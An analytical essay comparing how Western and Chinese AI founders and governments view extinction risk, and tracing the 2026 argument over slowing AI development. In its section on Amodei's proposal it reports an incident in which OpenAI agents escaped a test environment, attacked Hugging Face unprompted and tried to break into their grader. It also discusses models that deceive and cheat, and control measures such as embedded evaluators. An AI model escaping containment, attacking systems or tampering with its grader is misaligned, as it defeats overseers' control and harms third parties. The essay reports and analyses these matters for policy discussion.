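The three Western companies are weaker evidence of a national difference than they look, because each led to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that any group founding an AI company has a 20% chance of being afraid of extinction, in any country. The chance that three unconnected groups would all be afraid is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if the first group's fear spread to the other two, the chance is 20%. The chance that DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot would all be unafraid is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8,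 or about 41%. Under these assumptions, the chance of seeing both results with no difference between the countries is 20% × 41%, or about one in twelve.

Historical accident also explains the differences within the West, which the cultural explanation cannot. The fear was concentrated among people who read the same mailing lists, went to the same conferences and had the same donors, while the people building AI at Facebook, nearby, mostly ignored it.

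But some people reached the idea without belonging to the circle. Good and Wiener had it decades earlier, and Zhou Zhihua published his own version in a Chinese computing magazine. Others encountered the circle's ideas but did not found an AI company motivated by fear of extinction. Yang Zhilin spent years near the American debate before he started Moonshot. *Topology of "China AI"* describes an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies who debates on LessWrong before work. Brian Tse advised OpenAI, shared the circle's worries and went home to Beijing to found a consultancy. Contact with the circle was not enough to produce such a company, and what people could do next depended on who would fund them and how much the government would leave to them.

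A founder's early fear is also a poor guide to how safe his company's models are today. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* argues that without OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the reported difference in safety between American and Chinese models disappears. It cites Concordia's comparison of 47 advanced models and separate tests of how easily people can talk a model out of its safeguards. In the safeguard tests, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Chinese models did worse still. Hassabis and Musk had both worried about extinction long before their companies built Gemini and Grok.

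### Who needs which explanation

| Explanation | Company founders | Researchers | The Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | Weak | Weak | Some effect on how leaders see technology |
| Money and careers | Indirect, through the people founders met | Strong | Little |
| Position in the race | Partial | Partial | Strong |
| Embodied AGI | Weak | Mixed, since some believers are worried | Some, but mainly for economic reasons |
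| The state's role | Strong for what founders say, plausible for what they attempt | Weak for senior scientists | Strong |
| Chance | Strong | Weak | None |

Chance and the state's role together best explain the difference among founders. A few Westerners came to share the fear by chance, and they thought founding a company was a sensible response because American and British companies were free from state control. The difference among researchers needs another explanation, because the idea was available in China as well as the West, and Chinese scientists did take it up. But they lacked a large group of younger people with the time and salaries to work on it.

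These explanations lead to different predictions. If researchers mainly lack money, a few rich Chinese donors with official approval could change the field within several years, and Confucian tradition would not prevent it. If Chinese officials are calm because their country is behind, they should become less calm as Chinese laboratories catch up. Even after both changes, the next Chinese founder might still start a company out of curiosity, as Liang Wenfeng did with DeepSeek.

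## How the two histories shape the 2026 argument over slowing AI down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted its leaders on safety, asked the AI industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, the beginning of recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. Hugging Face is a website where developers share models. The agents had also tried to break into the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet by hijacking huge numbers of computers.

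He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

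Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon supported the plan, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins".

Amodei now supports delay, but he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to misbehave in instructive ways. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study how they misbehave. This is a good argument about laboratory work, but it applies less well to politics, because Amodei also wants time for the public to decide how to use AI, and governments could have started on that in 2023.

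### Who believes the warnings

Four days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. In the posts, reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he wrote that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives expressed their fear in private but toned down their language for the press. If so, critics are wrong to call the warnings advertising, because the executives' public statements understate their fear.

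The founders' history also helps Amodei here. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel published in November, Amodei (2026) recalls that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before he had a company to promote. This is his own origin story, but Altman's thanks to him in the 2015 essay support it.

Amodei's sincerity does not settle whether he should be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that the concern is genuine. He objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and is preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. He does not think such a company should help police itself. His objection is about what Anthropic stands to gain now, so nothing Amodei wrote in 2016 can answer it.

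Other Western critics disagree about whom the plan would help. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks Trump was right to refuse. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of stirring up a Cold War and notes that Amodei told CBS News he had "a hawkish position on China".

Chinese state media took the same view as Shultz, in harsher language. *Global Times* called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and *China Daily* called it a "coordinated play" by Amodei, Altman and Musk, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering". According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, *China Daily*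 saw the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited. Alberto wrongly attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping. It comes from a newspaper editorial, which commits China to much less than a statement by its leader would.

*China Daily* also wrote that a global framework without China "is not quite global". This criticism is accurate about Amodei's second step, which leaves China out, but unfair to his third, which includes it. In the same editorial, the newspaper called for the two countries to cooperate on dangers that neither could manage alone.

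One revealing Chinese response was a personal blog post that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published on 13 September. It went viral, and ChinaTalk translates part of it. Liu writes kernels, the small programs that make a chip do a model's arithmetic efficiently. He expected AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year. He kept working because he thought other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped. He feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves and leave everyone else with feeble versions.

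Liu wrote that he chose DeepSeek, and stayed, because it made powerful AI cheap and open, which might avert that future. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He thought this would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, a comparison that ChinaTalk calls abhorrent.

Apart from extinction, Liu's reasoning is very close to what Altman and Musk told each other in 2015. They argued that somebody would build the technology anyway and that a monopoly on it would be a disaster, so it was better to work for people who would share it. They feared a monopoly by Google, while Liu fears one by Anthropic, the American company that talks most about safety. Liu's reasons for joining DeepSeek as an employee do not show why Liang Wenfeng founded it, but they do show that at least one person at a leading Chinese laboratory now sincerely believes that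 somebody worse will win otherwise.

Chinese readers mostly agreed with Liu. Several prominent outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, published sympathetic reports, and people on technology forums called Anthropic "techno-fascist". DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to take it down.

ChinaTalk suggests why a long record of warnings does so little to persuade people in China. Political analysts in Beijing read the same essays and posts as Americans do, but explain them by looking at balance sheets and polls, and often miss how deeply the writers believe what they say. The author told a well-travelled Chinese acquaintance that Amodei wants democracies to dominate AI because he thinks democracy is better, and the acquaintance was baffled that there was nothing more to it. This is only one anecdote, but the habit is not unique to China, since Karpf also looks at the share sale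 before the essay.

Chinese media had treated Amodei much more kindly in January, when he published an earlier essay on the risks of AI. Calvin Duff studied how 61 Chinese sources covered that essay and three other Western ones, according to AI Frontiers. He found that 85% took no position on what they were reporting. Only 43% mentioned the rivalry between China and America, which is central to all four essays, and only 18% of those covering Amodei's essay did. One financial site translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities".

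The originals are freely available in China, so Duff thinks individual editors made most of these cuts without instructions. He estimates more than a million people read about the January essay. Many of them would have seen Amodei as a worried scientist, not as an opponent of their government, which may be partly why his September proposal felt like a betrayal.

### China in Google's place

In 2015 Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that if companies like his refused to build AI, they might simply leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead, that they already have far more computing power, and that their main task is to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to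 advanced chips was the most important factor anyone could control. He added that Anthropic refused to serve any company with a majority owner based in China, wherever in the world the company was.

The sequel gives a different account of why Anthropic exists. Amodei writes that its strategy is a "race to the top", in which a careful company makes its rivals more careful, rather than "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". For example, he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He also concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, which is the main objection to what he and the founders of OpenAI did. He no longer argues that Anthropic must build AI before rival companies do, but a few paragraphs later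 he still insists that authoritarian states, including China, must not build it first.

A country is a much harder rival to deal with than a company. Altman could try to hire the researchers whom Google wanted, and OpenAI could promise to help a safer competitor. Amodei has no such options with China, so he asks his own government to act. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants it to block sales of advanced chips to China, crack down on smuggling, and take measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American ones. Washington must be careful because China can retaliate by restricting rare earths, the metals used in missiles and drones.

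The danger has changed along with the rival. Amodei's argument about China relies mostly on one part of the founders' original worry, the fear of a permanent dictatorship. That fear is a more direct reason to want an American lead than the fear of extinction is. A system that escapes human control could kill everyone whichever country it came from, so an American lead would help prevent extinction only if the American builders were more careful.

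The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that Amodei wants America to slow down and to increase its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if the lead gives America time to slow down. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting it "as large as possible" to give democracies "breathing room". But Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", and 80,000 Hours puts the American lead at about six and a half months, which would cover only about half of a one-year delay. For any delay longer than the lead, China would have to slow down too. That depends on his third step, and he considers a global pause unlikely.

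*The New Indian Express* describes a mathematical model of such a race from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the country behind speeds up to overtake it. According to the newspaper, Subversion ends if the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if it gets fewer chips.

A simpler calculation with invented numbers suggests that both could matter. Suppose overtaking America is worth 100 points to China, China has a 30% chance of doing so if America slows down, and racing ahead brings a 10% risk of catastrophe. Racing is worthwhile if China's leaders count a catastrophe as a loss of less than 300 points, because 30% of 100 equals 10% of 300. If export controls reduce the chance of overtaking to 10%, racing is worthwhile only if they count it as a loss of less than 100. So the controls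 can help, but leaders who see no real risk of catastrophe will race in both cases, and they are less likely to believe a warning that comes with a demand to cut off their chips.

How soon powerful AI will arrive also matters to the argument over export controls. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* argues that Anthropic's case for the controls depends on its belief that powerful AI is only a few years away. If AI takes more than a decade to change the world, the controls give China time and a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If Chan is right about why Chinese founders are calm, the two sides disagree about export controls partly for the same reason they disagree about extinction.

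Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai thinks the pressure may backfire in another way. Chinese companies are now trying to catch up with closed American models. In an article from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, she argues that more American pressure would shift the competition to open models, which anyone can use. Chinese companies are strong in open models, and nobody can slow down a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

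By early 2025, American executives with very different views about extinction agreed that China was the rival, so the argument about China does not come only from fear of extinction. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese global domination. The day after Trump's inauguration that January, Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

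### Inspectors inside companies, regulators outside them

Amodei's embedded evaluators would work permanently inside an AI company. They would check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei wanted a law to require them. He also wanted the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, limit the speed of AI development, and prevent AI systems from taking over the research completely.

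The idea comes out of a history in which founders made their own rules. DeepMind negotiated an ethics board with Google, and OpenAI wrote a charter that let the company itself decide when it applied. Outsiders could not check either arrangement. Embedded evaluators would be an improvement, but Amodei describes them as verifying and reporting. He does not give them the power to stop a project, which they would need to prevent a loss of control.

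China has not proposed anything similar. According to CNA, its government relies on duties for developers, official standards, security assessments and outside testing. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users must keep the final decision. China is also drafting a compulsory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first in the world.

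Chinese officials can also make companies wait. In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules, and released several major products once the rules took effect that August. No American company had to accept that kind of delay that year. But rules that apply when a product reaches the public would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents, which escaped from a test. Someone inside the company watching how it trained and tested its models would have had a better chance of noticing. The American proposal offers better information than the Chinese system, but less power to act on it.

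Chinese developers' own answer is to let outsiders download and inspect their models. After the July attack, Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to analyse what had happened because the American models available to it were more restricted and less useful for the job. But people can also remove an open model's safeguards, and inspecting a finished model reveals little about how fast its developers are building the next one.

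Neither system would easily support an agreement between the two countries. Amodei describes four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he models on the Cold War treaties that limited nuclear missiles. *The New Indian Express* points out that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but each country would have to let people the other trusted into its most valuable companies.

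### Extinction and human control

American founders tend to ask whether AI will kill everyone, while Chinese officials more often ask whether people will stay in control of it. Tse, quoted by CNA, says experts in the two countries largely agree about the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

Talking about extinction makes a pause seem reasonable, because a year's delay is small compared with a much better chance of survival. When people talk about control instead, the problem sounds like one for engineers and regulators, who can improve control without slowing AI down. Gao Wen's speech in Hong Kong followed this second line of reasoning, supporting limits on certain systems but not on progress as such.

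The word "control" also leaves open who should have it. In his September essay, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI an immediate risk to the Communist Party's grip on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026). He also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as dangers to China's infrastructure. Chen could therefore fear even an AI that obeys its makers perfectly, if those makers are American.

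The division is far from complete. At a forum in Beijing on 4 July, Zeng Yi said there had always been a risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction, as 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reports. In the same speech he called controlling AI a human responsibility that people must never forget. He connects the two because he sees losing control of AI as the way extinction would happen.

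American officials have started to use language that would sound familiar in Beijing. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that he wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Negotiators can agree on a phrase like this without agreeing whether the danger is a broken power grid or human extinction.

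### Where the two countries moved closer

Chinese leaders spoke more openly about loss of control in 2026. Xi used the phrase in July. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about advanced models that escape from test environments and attack real systems, as OpenAI's agents had done. By then the regulator's safety framework, which includes a scenario of an AI seeking power, had been public for two years.

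The strongest statement appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. I. J. Good used the same English phrase in 1965. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), is a little looser, and some readers take it to mean a burst of intelligence. Matt Sheehan said the article contained the strongest language on existential risk so far in such an authoritative outlet.

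*Qiushi* is authoritative, but an article in it is not automatically government policy, and this one does not call for slowing down. In July the journal had published a commentary entitled "Let technology always be a human tool", in Sinocism's translation. The two articles are compatible, because anyone who wants AI to remain a tool has good reason to warn that it could develop goals of its own. But only the later article describes how AI might stop being a tool.

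Chinese companies have also become more open about recursive self-improvement. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AI as capable as people, but do not yet take seriously the possibility of AI far more capable than people. This would explain how a company can pursue self-improvement without alarm, and would put these companies in roughly the same position as Liang, who expected AI to build its own next version but did not expect an intelligence explosion.

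The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in 2024, under President Biden, according to NDTV, and returned to the subject after Trump and Xi met in May 2026. American support for a slowdown was weak from the start. On 8 September, before Amodei's essay, Bessent had "poured cold water" on the idea of pacing, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted him to raise it with China anyway. Later that month he met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng to discuss trade and AI. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports his description of the meeting as "very successful". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the official Chinese account, which described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

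Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent announced in November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. The short official Chinese record adds little detail. An alert channel could help keep either government from mistaking an accident for an act of war if a swarm of agents from one country attacked computers in the other, but it would not slow AI development.

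The quarrel in the press continued after the talks. On 23 November the *New York Times* published an opinion article predicting that China would soon panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* replied that Americans were the ones panicking, and that China would keep AI "secure and controllable" while spreading it through the economy. A week earlier, *Qiushi* had warned of a threat to human survival.

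### Do the founders' histories matter at all?

Export controls, national rivalry and the accidents of 2026 explain a good deal of these positions, and might be enough to explain them without the 1990s mailing lists. Amodei's history can explain why the attack on Hugging Face alarmed him, but not why he wrote in September 2026. He had held his fears for ten years without making this proposal, and both of his reasons for slowing down were only months old.

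Alexandr Wang's change of mind is even harder to trace to his past. He had told Trump to win the AI war, but by November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he was warning that people might lose control of a self-improving AI and that the industry had to leave its "default path", Common Dreams reports. His background was the same, but he had since seen much more capable models.

The chip controls also shaped the Chinese replies more than the origins of Chinese companies did. Cai observes that three successive American administrations have treated China as the main rival in AI. A Chinese state newspaper would probably have attacked any American plan that included fewer chips for China, whoever proposed it. Slowing down can be discussed openly in China. In an interview with the People's Daily (2026), the Party's newspaper, Zeng said it was better to slow the pace slightly and lay solid foundations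 for safety than to rush humanity into a danger from which it could not recover. *China Daily* treated a similar idea as sinister when Amodei proposed it together with export controls.

Rivalry with China does not explain why Amodei wants to slow AI down, though. Trump also wants to keep China behind, and Bessent has said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, yet Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". The incidents don't explain the disagreement either, because everyone had heard about the same attack. Amodei saw it as a small version of a catastrophe, and a Chinese regulator saw it as a reason for stricter supervision.

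The founders' past helps more to explain what kind of plan Amodei proposed. He wants his company to stay at the front and set an example, and he wants the companies he trusts to agree among themselves before anyone approaches China. Someone who simply feared extinction might have closed his company or asked for a ban. Altman wrote to Musk in much the same spirit as Amodei in 2015, and OpenAI's charter stated that the company had to be on the cutting edge to have any influence. Liang made no such argument to DeepSeek's investors.

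A proposal to slow AI down without restricting chip exports would help show how much of the Chinese hostility comes from the export controls and how much from distrust of the people making the proposal. Amodei has not offered one. In his November sequel, he asked the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".
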